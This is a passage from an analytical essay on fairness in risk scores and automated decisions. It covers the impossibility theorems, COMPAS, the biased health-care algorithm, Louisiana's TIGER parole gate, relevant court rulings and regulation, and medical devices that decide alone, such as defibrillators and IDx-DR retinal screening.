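Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sets of figures are linked by arithmetic. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, and write FPR for the false positive rate, FNR for the false negative rate and PPV for positive predictive value. The tool correctly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) people and wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR people. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Therefore

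*N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR = *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing both sides by *N* × (1 − *p*) gives

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people would reoffend. The tool flags 350 of them, along with 233 of the 500 who would not, so the false positive rate is about 47 per cent. In the second group, 300 would reoffend. The tool flags 210 of them, along with 140 of the 700 who would not, so the false positive rate is 20 per cent.

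In ProPublica's data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS's positive predictive value and false negative rate had matched its overall figures in both groups, its false positive rates would still have been about 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants. Most, but not all, of the gap that ProPublica reported would therefore have remained. Chouldechova found large gaps even with a stricter threshold that counted only scores above 7 as high risk.

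Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express probabilities. They consider three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who will not. Scores can meet all three only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or prediction is perfect.

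The reason takes only a few lines to show. When scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*. Let *x* be the average score of people who will reoffend and *y* the average score of people who will not. Then *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to

*y*/(1 − *x*) = *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so the base rates must be the same too. The exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and the left side is undefined. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

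The theorem applies to any method of estimating risk, including a judge's assessment. Replacing COMPAS with judges would leave the conflict in place and make it harder to see, because judges seldom write down their probability estimates.

### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

All these calculations treat the recorded outcome as the truth. In Broward County the outcome was a new arrest, but courts want to know about new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Many people recorded as law-abiding may therefore have committed crimes without being caught.

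Arrest records can mislead a test of fairness if police catch offenders in one group more often. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people each include 400 who commit a new crime. Police arrest half of the offenders in the first group and a quarter of those in the second, so the recorded base rates are 20 and 10 per cent, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. A tool that predicted arrests accurately on average would assign the first group twice the risk, and it would pass a calibration test because the test uses the same arrest records.

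In medicine, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) could measure this kind of error because it had a second outcome to compare with the first. The paper studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. At the hospital it examined, a score in the top 3 per cent automatically identified a patient for the programme. Doctors considered whether to enrol other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

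The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients with their later costs and health. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

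The algorithm was biased because it predicted cost as a stand-in for need, even though it did not use race as an input. Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in costs than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers attribute this gap to barriers such as transport, work and mistrust of doctors, and to how doctors treat Black patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest, changing only the outcome the models predicted. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1 per cent of the patients in its top 3 per cent were Black. When it predicted active chronic conditions, the share was 26.7 per cent. The better-known rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent comes from a separate simulation, which replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the gap in health disappeared. The patients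 selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for those selected by the cost model, but the programme was meant to help people with complex health needs.

This is some of the strongest evidence about a source of algorithmic bias, because the researchers could change the outcome the algorithm predicted and see the result. But it concerns only one hospital's patients, and the new outcome, a count of conditions, could still understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, because they may have undiagnosed conditions.

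### Which measure should govern?

When a score cannot satisfy every definition of fairness, somebody has to choose between them. Researchers have defended at least four answers.

Supporters of equal calibration want a score to mean the same level of risk for every group. If a score of 7 meant a 60 per cent risk for one group and a 40 per cent risk for another, a judge would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently. COMPAS scores had roughly this problem for men and women. ProPublica found that 61.2 per cent of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 per cent of women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

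But calibration doesn't rule out deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. Twenty per cent of each racial group would reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk above 30 per cent. He uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants and gives them all a risk of 20 per cent. His scores are calibrated for both groups and he applies the same threshold to both, yet everyone he detains is Black.

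A second view puts equal error rates first, so that people who would not reoffend do not face a higher risk of jail because of their group. Chouldechova showed that if flagging a defendant as high risk adds a fixed amount to the sentence, the average difference between two groups' non-reoffenders is that amount multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and a penalty of 12 extra months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not. She suggests that accepting unequal predictive values may sometimes be better, for example by setting different thresholds for the two groups.

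But a group's false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. In the earlier example, the tool wrongly flagged 233 of 500 people who would not reoffend. If police arrested 500 more harmless people from that group and the tool cleared them all, the false positive rate would fall from 47 to 23 per cent. The figures would look much fairer, but the 233 people would be no better off and the police would have arrested 500 people for little reason.

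Equalising the rates can also lead to more deaths or injuries. Corbett-Davies and colleagues built their own risk model from 3,377 Broward County cases and compared different rules for detaining 30 per cent of defendants. They estimated that released defendants would commit 7 per cent more violent crime under a rule that equalised false positive rates than under the rule that best protected the public. About 14 per cent of the people detained under the equalising rule would be low-risk defendants whom the other rule would release. These estimates rely on arrest records, so they may be wrong if police detect violence more often in one group.

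A single threshold for everyone, the third position, best protected the public. This rule follows from the calculation in the first section, provided that each kind of error does the same harm whatever the person's race. Its appeal is that two people with the same risk get the same decision.

The single threshold also produced a large disparity. Among defendants in the same data who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would have detained 32 per cent of those who were Black and 14 per cent of those who were white. Its supporters can attribute this gap to the groups' different distributions of risk, but only if the risk estimates are right. In the invented example of uneven policing, a single threshold for the risk of arrest would set a different threshold for each group's risk of crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation also leaves out harms that build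 up over time, such as the effect of repeated detention on a neighbourhood.

The fourth position concerns why evidence is predictive. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two systems that send police to the same neighbourhoods. One uses historical crime data, and the other uses evenly spaced cameras that record crimes as they happen. The camera footage would still be good evidence in a society that had never segregated housing or underinvested in some districts. Much of the historical data would not, because those injustices helped to concentrate crime in particular places.

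Evidence passes the counterfactual independence test if it would keep its value in a similar world without the relevant injustice. If it fails, officials should be more cautious about using it to punish or restrict people. The test's proponents think COMPAS largely fails, because its predictors include prior arrests, address and employment. But failing the test can strengthen the case for using evidence to help people. For example, if poor housing makes a treatment less likely to work, that is a reason to offer housing support rather than withhold the treatment.

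The distinction between punishing and helping is useful, and the statistical measures miss it, but the test is hard to apply. A person's past offences are among the best predictors of future ones, and Loi and colleagues say that whether past offences pass the test depends on why they predict reoffending. They argue that reasonable confidence about the counterfactual world is enough, as it is for other causal claims. That may be true for postcodes and credit, but two informed people could easily disagree about criminal records, and no court has data from a just society to settle the matter. The test also gives no threshold, and it would count against judges who rely on the same records.

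The choice of fairness measure should probably depend on what a flag does to people. When a flag imposes a burden that nobody can later correct, such as the denial of a parole hearing, the false positive rate deserves the most weight because it measures how often the tool harms people for no benefit. When a score allocates scarce help, it matters most whether people with the same score have the same need, which is why Obermeyer and colleagues chose calibration against health. In both cases, the choice of outcome comes first, because a poorly chosen outcome can make any of the measures misleading.

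### Fairness in detecting pedestrians

Fairness is a simpler problem for driving systems. A car's software may detect some pedestrians less reliably than others, such as children, because they are small, or people with dark skin in poor light. The relevant measure is the false negative rate for each group. The conflict between error rates and predictive value hardly arises here, because a false alarm is usually a shadow or a sign, which doesn't belong to any group of pedestrians. Researchers can also check whether a person was in the road, so the outcome doesn't depend on police records.

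Tests of pedestrian-detection software may not show whether the cars people drive are fair. Researchers can run the software on street photographs and count the people it misses in each group, but a car on the road may use different software, combine its cameras with radar, and have several chances to detect a pedestrian as it approaches. These differences could remove a gap found in photographs, or leave it in place if all the sensors work poorly in the same conditions. A gap in research software is a good reason to test the cars, but regulators can't infer from it how large the gap is on the road.

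A test of the cars would have to record whether each one stopped in time, with enough trials for every group, both in daylight and in the dark. If there were no failures in 3,000 trials with adult dummies and 60 with child dummies, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.1 per cent for adults and 5 per cent for children. A manufacturer could truthfully report a perfect record for both groups, even though the evidence for children would be much weaker.

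### What a fairness test should report

Anyone can calculate a dozen fairness measures and publish the one that looks best, and health researchers have not agreed on a standard that would prevent this. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that there are checklists for spotting bias but no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models in use. Until there is one, a buyer should at least ask for the counts behind the percentages, as in ProPublica's table, so that others can calculate the measures they prefer.

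The counts also show how much of a difference chance could explain. From ProPublica's figures, the 95 per cent interval for the false positive rate is about 43 to 47 per cent for Black defendants and 21 to 26 per cent for white defendants, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The 4-point difference in predictive value is less certain, with an interval from about 0 to 8 points. Estimates for smaller groups are far less certain. If a county had records of only 50 people from one group who did not reoffend, and its tool had flagged 15 of them, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 44 per cent. A finding of "no significant difference" for such a group would be very weak evidence that the tool was fair.

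Testers should report which outcome the developers chose, how it differs from what the decision-maker cares about, and whether the results change with another reasonable outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because the hospital held data on both cost and health. Courts have a harder task, but they can compare results for all arrests, arrests for violent crime and convictions. If the racial gap differs greatly between them, the choice of outcome matters.

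Finally, the test of an algorithm should apply the same measures to the people it is compared with. ProPublica's table gives no error rates for Broward County's judges, but Obermeyer and colleagues examined the decisions of doctors who used the algorithm. The doctors made many of the final decisions about who joined the care programme, and 19.2 per cent of the patients enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3 per cent, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have made it 26.9 per cent. The doctors corrected only a small part of the algorithm's bias, even though they could see the patients' records.

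## What must be proved before a score may decide someone's liberty?

Under the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, the state's parole board may grant parole only to prisoners with a low-risk rating from "a validated risk assessment instrument". This condition took effect on 1 August 2024, and the instrument in use is a computerised scoring system called TIGER. The board cannot override a higher rating, whereas the doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study could choose patients whom the algorithm had ranked lower, although they did little to correct it.

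The statute restricts only the granting of parole, but officials also cancel hearings that cannot end in release. In April 2025 ProPublica described Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair and was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his hearing, he learned by letter that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have moderate or high ratings, although some of them could not have sought parole anyway. Seven national experts told ProPublica that no other state uses scores to automatically exclude large parts of its prison population from parole.

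### From allocating help to refusing release

TIGER stands for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant, as part of an effort to reduce prison populations. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that prisons would use it to find the people most likely to reoffend and give them extensive counselling, therapy and job training.

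When prisons use a risk score to assign courses, a prisoner wrongly rated as a moderate risk only has to take a course he didn't need. When the score decides who can get parole, the same mistake can keep him in prison for years longer, so a cut-off that makes sense for assigning courses may be much too low for refusing release.

TIGER's other creator, Ed Shihadeh, does seem to have had parole decisions in mind, though. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) reported that the score already guided them, and that law students used it to argue for their clients' release. An earlier tool called LARNA had rated the vast majority of prisoners as medium risk, and Shihadeh complained that as a result almost no one got out, including people who posed little risk. He wanted a score that could identify people who were safe to release. The 2024 law treats a moderate score as a sufficient reason to refuse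 release, but that doesn't follow from a low score being a good reason to grant it.

The law did this by merging two older routes to parole. Before 2024, a unanimous panel could release a prisoner whatever his risk rating. A majority was enough for some prisoners if they met a list of conditions, including a low-risk rating and, as Justia's *2020 Louisiana Laws* (2020) records, 12 months without a major disciplinary offence. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) required both a unanimous vote and most of those conditions, including the low-risk rating, and raised the 12 months to 36. Justia's *2017 Louisiana Laws* (2017) shows that the low-risk condition already applied to one class of prisoners, but the 2024 law stopped unanimous panels from releasing prisoners who did not meet it.

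### What does "validated" mean?

The statute doesn't specify how accurate a validated instrument must be, who must validate it or how often. It leaves approval to the head of the corrections department, which helped to build TIGER and also runs the prisons. A state regulation published by Justia adds that the instrument must be validated for Louisiana's offenders. This is sensible, because tools often lose accuracy when they are used on a new population. But the regulation also says that the parole committee "will consider" the score, which suggests that the score is advisory.

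LSU said TIGER was "at least 80%" accurate, compared with 62 per cent for LARNA. The developers had the advantage of 15 years of records on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana prisons. Selective labels are also a smaller problem here than at bail, because most prisoners with fixed sentences eventually go home and their outcomes can be recorded.

There seems to be no published AUC, sensitivity or false positive rate for TIGER, however, and the accuracy figure can't replace them. LSU gives a five-year return-to-prison rate of 42 per cent. Take 1,000 prisoners, of whom 420 would return and 580 would not. A tool that is 80 per cent accurate makes 200 mistakes, but they could fall in very different places:

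| | Every mistake is a missed case | Every mistake is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would return | 220 | 420 |
| Flagged, would not return | 0 | 200 |
| Not flagged, would return | 200 | 0 |
| Not flagged, would not return | 580 | 380 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 34% |

The first tool would not wrongly exclude anyone from parole, while the second would exclude about a third of the people who could safely go home. Real tools fall between the two, and a legislator who has only the accuracy figure can't tell where a particular tool falls.

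The cut-off the developers tested also matters. TIGER has three risk categories, and the legal cut-off is between low and moderate. A test that counted only high-risk prisoners as flagged would give no error rate for people like Alexander.

An LSU researcher described ten-fold cross-validation for newer versions of the algorithm, which are separate for men and women. This method divides the data into ten parts, fits the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. It is a decent check that a model hasn't just memorised its data, but it is not external validation, because all ten parts come from the same records.

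### How much of the fall in parole is due to the score?

Louisiana's parole board freed 185 prisoners in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years in office, down from 858 in the two years before, ProPublica reported in January 2026. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. These figures don't support attributing the whole decline to the algorithm.

Before Landry took office, about 48 per cent of hearings ended in parole. At that rate, the board would have freed about 343 people in 714 hearings. It freed 185, so it also became much harsher towards the prisoners it did hear. Landry has appointed five of its seven members, and all members present must now agree to a release. A unanimity rule can greatly reduce releases even if no member changes their mind. If three members each voted yes in 70 per cent of cases, independently, a majority would approve 78 per cent of applications, but all three would approve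 only 34 per cent.

The fall in hearings has several causes too. Prisoners now need a clean disciplinary record for three years instead of one. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) also lists longer waits after a refusal, up to five years for violent and sex offences. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, points out that reforms in 2017 caused a temporary surge in eligible prisoners, which ended before Landry took office. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024) summarises a separate law that ended parole for most offences committed on or after 1 August 2024. That law will reduce hearings more as people sentenced under it reach the point when they could previously have applied.

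Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' ratings, or about 16 a month. This figure partly isolates the score's effect. If half of those hearings would have succeeded, the score prevented about 8 paroles a month, at a time when the monthly total had fallen from 32 to 6. The estimate is rough, because prisoners with moderate ratings may have had a worse than even chance of parole, and others never had a hearing scheduled.

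The longer-term forecasts also cover all the changes together. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) cites a projection by the Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, that the rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034. So far the population has risen by about 1,700 under Landry, from roughly 28,000.

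### The state's case for the gate

Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, said that hopeless applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. This is hard to accept, because the board's own reports show that the number of cases it heard fell by 40 per cent between 2016 and 2023. Even if there had been a backlog, the state could have used TIGER to decide whom to hear first. A wrong score would then have delayed a hearing rather than prevented it, so much weaker evidence would have been enough to justify using the scores.

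Landry argued that early release returned violent and unreformed criminals to their neighbourhoods, and the board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, has said that the reforms will improve public safety. They may prevent some crimes by keeping people in prison longer. But most of these prisoners will leave eventually, and those who serve their full terms go home without parole supervision. According to the corrections department's 2023 report, 40.3 per cent of people released at the end of their sentences reoffended within five years, compared with 22.2 per cent of those released on parole. Parole boards try to choose safer people, so the gap doesn't prove that parole prevents crime, but it also doesn't support the claim that parolees were the main problem.

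### What courts have demanded elsewhere

Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence after a COMPAS report rated him a high risk. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), he argued that he could not challenge the score because the supplier kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence, but ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

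The court also required written warnings in reports that contain COMPAS scores, including that the method is a trade secret, that the scores describe groups, that studies have raised questions about how the tool classifies minority offenders, and that its designers did not develop it for sentencing. Warnings are a weak safeguard, because a judge who learns that a score may be inaccurate still doesn't know how inaccurate. The court's limit on the score's authority is more useful. A rule like Louisiana's would plainly violate that limit, since it lets no other reason for release outweigh a moderate rating.

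*Loomis* doesn't bind Louisiana, and it concerned sentencing, where defendants have stronger rights. The US Supreme Court held in *Greenholtz v. Nebraska* (1979) that prisoners have no constitutional right to parole as such. A more promising challenge might rely on the ban on increasing a punishment retroactively. Sonja Starr, a law professor quoted by ProPublica, thinks the Louisiana law may do this, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence. Under *Garner v. Jones* (2000), prisoners would have to show that the new rule created a significant risk of longer imprisonment. No court seems to have ruled on this for TIGER.

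Canada's Supreme Court asked more directly for evidence. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected that the federal prison service was assessing him with psychological and risk tools that nobody had shown to be valid for Indigenous prisoners. By statute, the service must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the court ruled that the service had broken this duty because it had known about the concern for years and kept using the tools without checking whether they were valid for these prisoners.

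The Ewert case matters because it made the prison service responsible for researching whether its tools worked. The service already holds the thousands of records needed to test a score. A prisoner can't obtain them, so if the burden fell on prisoners, in practice nobody would do the test. Ewert didn't have to prove that the tools were biased, and the court didn't find that they were. It also rejected his constitutional claims.

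### A federal tool with a duty to recheck it

In US federal prisons, a score heavily influences release, but under a stricter law. The First Step Act of 2018 led to PATTERN, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending as minimum, low, medium or high. Eligible prisoners earn time credits by taking part in programmes. Those with minimum or low ratings can use the credits to move earlier to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release. Others generally must lower their rating first, although a warden can approve an exception for a halfway house or home confinement.

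Congress required the Justice Department to validate PATTERN every year, publish the results and look for unwarranted disparities. The department's 2021 review found coding errors that had put some prisoners in the wrong category, and the department issued a corrected version. The review also found that the tool predicted too much or too little reoffending for some racial groups.

These findings reflect badly on PATTERN, but publishing them gives more reason to trust the arrangement than silence would. Louisiana's statute has no equivalent duty, so a coding error in TIGER could keep people in prison without anyone outside the department hearing of it. Publication doesn't repair the harm already done, though, and a federal prisoner in the wrong category may have stayed in prison for months before the review. A score with this much power therefore needs its code checked before use and every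 year afterwards.

### General rules for high-stakes systems

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum requiring federal agencies to take special precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. Agencies must test such a system before use in conditions that reflect its real purpose, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. Senior officials can waive these requirements. The memorandum sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't apply to state prisons.

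The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its high-risk rules to many systems that authorities use to assess whether someone will offend or reoffend. It bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Suppliers of high-risk systems must use suitable data, document how the system works, declare its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

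Both sets of rules require a process but no particular result. An agency could test a tool properly, find that it wrongly flags a third of harmless people, record this and keep using it. These rules still improve on Louisiana's position, because a court or newspaper could then ask why the agency accepted wrongly flagging a third.

### Can a group rate justify keeping one person in prison?

Experts told ProPublica that a tool like TIGER may correctly predict that 40 out of 100 people will reoffend, but cannot identify which 40. The National Institute of Corrections, a federal agency that advises prisons, likewise distinguishes a tool's predictions about groups from a parole board's predictions about individuals.

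Taken literally, this objection would rule out human forecasts too. A board member who believes a prisoner has changed is relying on experience of other prisoners who seemed to have changed. Some of them reoffended, so she can't identify the 40 with certainty either.

A better version of the objection is that a hearing may be able to divide the group further. Suppose a board hears 100 prisoners with moderate ratings and picks out the 50 who seem safest. If 12 of those 50 would reoffend, compared with 28 of the others, the board has found a group with a risk of 24 per cent inside one with a risk of 40 per cent. A gate would discard that information. But if the board's choices are no better than chance, the gate does not reduce accuracy, and Angelova and colleagues' study of bail judges is a reason not to assume that the board would choose well.

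Louisiana could have tested this before it changed the law. From 2018 to 2024, board members saw TIGER scores and could still release people with moderate ratings. Alonzo Allen had the same moderate rating as Alexander and a similar criminal history, but in 2021 his warden spoke for him and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was sober, working as a truck driver and complying with his parole.

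One success proves very little, but the state has records of many such cases. It could compare prisoners with moderate ratings whom the board released with those who were refused and later served their full terms. The comparison would need to account for differences in age and supervision, but it would be far more informative than the overall gap between parolees and other released prisoners, which could arise because the board followed the scores.

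### When a prisoner can't improve the score

Most of TIGER's inputs are facts about a prisoner's past, including his crimes, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and any earlier parole revocations. Alexander once broke his parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and three decades later this still counted heavily against him. ProPublica reports that nothing he does in prison to rehabilitate himself counts toward his score.

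Parole gives prisoners a reason to behave well and take courses, and a score they can't change removes that reason for everyone above the cutoff. That holds even if past behaviour predicts future behaviour and a course certificate adds little accuracy, as supporters of the tool could argue and may well be right about. The Louisiana statute requires 100 hours of pre-release programming where available, drug treatment where needed and three years of good conduct, yet none of this helps a prisoner with a moderate rating get parole.

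The First Step Act deals with the problem by requiring that PATTERN include factors that prisoners can reasonably be expected to change. Completed programmes and disciplinary offences both affect a prisoner's rating, which prison staff reassess regularly. If including such factors makes the tool slightly less accurate, the loss may be acceptable, and developers can measure it by comparing models with and without them.

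Old records also raise a fairness problem. Megan Stevenson told ProPublica that Black and white people use illegal drugs at about the same rate, but that police arrest Black people more often because they patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily. She added that using employment history implies that poor people should be less eligible for parole than rich people. Black people make up nearly two-thirds of Louisiana's prisoners, so the state should at least publish TIGER's error rates by race.

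### Is there a right to a human decision?

Keith Jones, a former member of Louisiana's parole board, asked why the state should have a board at all if a score can take away its power. The strongest reply is that a score is just a more precise version of the fixed rules that legislatures have always used to limit parole. A law that denies parole to anyone with two convictions for armed robbery gives them no hearing on whether they have changed, yet few people would say that it violates a right to a human decision.

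But a prisoner can read the armed robbery rule and check whether it applies to him, and voters can read it too. TIGER's effect depends on weights and cut-offs that the legislature never enacted, and the corrections department could change who qualifies by approving a new version. Alexander told the reporters that prisoners have no idea how the scores work. If a legislature wants a score to have the authority of a fixed rule, it should probably have to publish the formula as part of the rule.

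A 2016 EU directive on police and criminal justice data prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that seriously harm a person, unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least a right to human intervention. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar rule in general data protection law. A credit agency had argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it.

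That reasoning fits a parole gate well, since the score has already decided the case of any prisoner it excludes. Human intervention would help such a prisoner only if the reviewer had the power to let his case proceed. Evidence about human oversight would have to show whether reviewers use that power well.

### The right to test the score

In *Loomis*, the court thought it important that the defendant could check the answers and public records that went into his score. Such a check can catch a wrong date of birth or a conviction that belongs to someone else, but not a badly chosen weight, a coding error like PATTERN's or a cut-off that flags too many harmless people.

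American judges may soon have to examine the reliability of machine-generated evidence at trial. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence for public comment. It would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness and a human giving the same evidence would have to qualify as an expert. The party would have to show that the output is based on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system applied those methods reliably to the facts. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

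The proposal would do little for prisoners, because the federal rules of evidence generally don't apply at sentencing and don't govern state parole boards. It would let a company in a contract dispute demand proof that a machine's output was reliable, but it wouldn't give that right to a man facing five more years in prison because of a score.

A useful right to test a score would give a prisoner's lawyer the formula, the inputs for that prisoner and the error counts at the cut-off that excluded him. The lawyer could then recalculate the score and see whether one disputed entry, such as a 30-year-old curfew violation, made the difference between low and moderate risk. Independent researchers would need the underlying records, with names removed, to check the error counts. Suppliers' objection that disclosure would give away trade secrets is weak in TIGER's case, because a public university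 and a state department built it with public money.

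## Which medical decisions do machines make alone, and what proof was asked for?

Medicine has let machines decide alone in a few cases like that of the defibrillator in a railway station. Somebody in cardiac arrest is unconscious and has a few minutes to live, so nobody can contest the device's decision in time, whereas a prisoner's lawyer could spend weeks checking a risk score. The proof therefore has to exist before anyone installs the defibrillator. In the older cases, experts specified in advance how many errors they would accept.

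### When a defibrillator may shock

An automated external defibrillator reads the heart's electrical activity through two pads on the chest and decides whether a shock could help. A shock can stop ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering in which the heart pumps no blood, and some forms of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm. It doesn't help a heart with no electrical activity (asystole). Fully automatic models deliver the shock themselves. Semi-automatic ones require a bystander to press a button, which works only if the software has detected a rhythm to shock.

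In 1997 an American Heart Association task force, led by Richard Kerber, set accuracy goals for each heart rhythm and a minimum number of recordings for testing them.

| Rhythm | Right decision | Goal | Minimum recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation with large waves | Shock | Sensitivity above 90% | 200 |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | Sensitivity above 75% | 50 |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Specificity above 99% | 100 |
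| Other rhythms that need no shock, such as atrial fibrillation | No shock | Specificity above 95% | 30 |
| Asystole | No shock | Specificity above 95% | 100 |

The task force tolerated more missed cases than wrong shocks, even though untreated fibrillation is almost always fatal. One reason is that a shock can cause fibrillation in a healthy heart, and a bystander may attach the pads to someone who has only fainted. Another is that the device repeats its analysis every couple of minutes, so it can correct a missed case but can't undo a shock.

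Repeated readings are also a reason to favour high specificity. If errors in successive readings were independent, a device with 90 per cent sensitivity would detect fibrillation at least once in two readings 99 per cent of the time. But the risk of a wrong shock would also grow with each reading. Over five readings, a person who needs no shock would have a 23 per cent chance of receiving at least one if specificity were 95 per cent, but 5 per cent if it were 99 per cent. In practice, a device that misreads a patient once is more likely to misread the same patient again, so the real differences are smaller.

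The tests are cheap to repeat because they use stored recordings, and cardiologists can agree on what each recording shows. But some of the samples are small. By the rule of three, a device that made no mistakes on 30 recordings of other harmless rhythms could still have an error rate of about 10 per cent. Tests on recordings also can't detect a flat battery or a faulty circuit. In 2015, after years of recalls, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that these defibrillators would need premarket approval, its most demanding route to market.

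### An eye test that no doctor reads

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. IDx-DR looks for this damage, diabetic retinopathy, in photographs that clinic staff take after brief training. If the photographs are good enough, it either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months, without a doctor having to look at the images.

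Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the decisive trial in 2018. They recruited 900 people with diabetes but no known retinopathy at ten American primary care clinics. Before the trial, they set goals of 85 per cent sensitivity and 82.5 per cent specificity for detecting more than mild disease. Specialist graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin made the reference diagnosis from wider-field photographs and retinal scans, without seeing the software's output. Among the 819 patients whose results the team could analyse, the software achieved 87.2 per cent sensitivity and 90.7 per cent specificity.

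Fixing the goals beforehand mattered because Abràmoff had founded the company that makes IDx-DR. The company controlled neither the targets nor the graders, so it could not change a threshold after seeing the results. But sensitivity exceeded its goal only narrowly, and its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could be below the goal.

In a clinic where 10 per cent of patients have more than mild disease, these rates would mean 87 correct referrals, 84 unnecessary ones and 13 missed cases for every 1,000 people tested. An unnecessary referral takes up an afternoon at the eye clinic. A missed patient should be tested again within a year. That is a long wait for somebody with advanced disease, but usually not for somebody whose disease has just passed the mild stage.

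### De Novo and 510(k)

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 through its De Novo route, which is for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices. The maker has to show that general rules, together with controls written for that kind of device, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. A successful application creates a new category of device.

Later makers can use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This means that it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. The technology may differ as long as it doesn't raise new kinds of safety question. EyeArt, a competing retinal system, reached the market this way in 2020.

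The 510(k) route lets makers rely on what others have already proved, often without a trial on patients. This works well enough for a new thermometer but is riskier for diagnostic software, because two programs can agree on clear photographs and disagree on blurred ones. EyeArt's maker ran its own clinical study, which is much better evidence of equivalence than a comparison of technical descriptions.

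### A machine that doses insulin

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood sugar, but too much can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death within hours. An automated insulin delivery system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose from a pump. Nobody approves each dose, and most patients are asleep for about a third of them.

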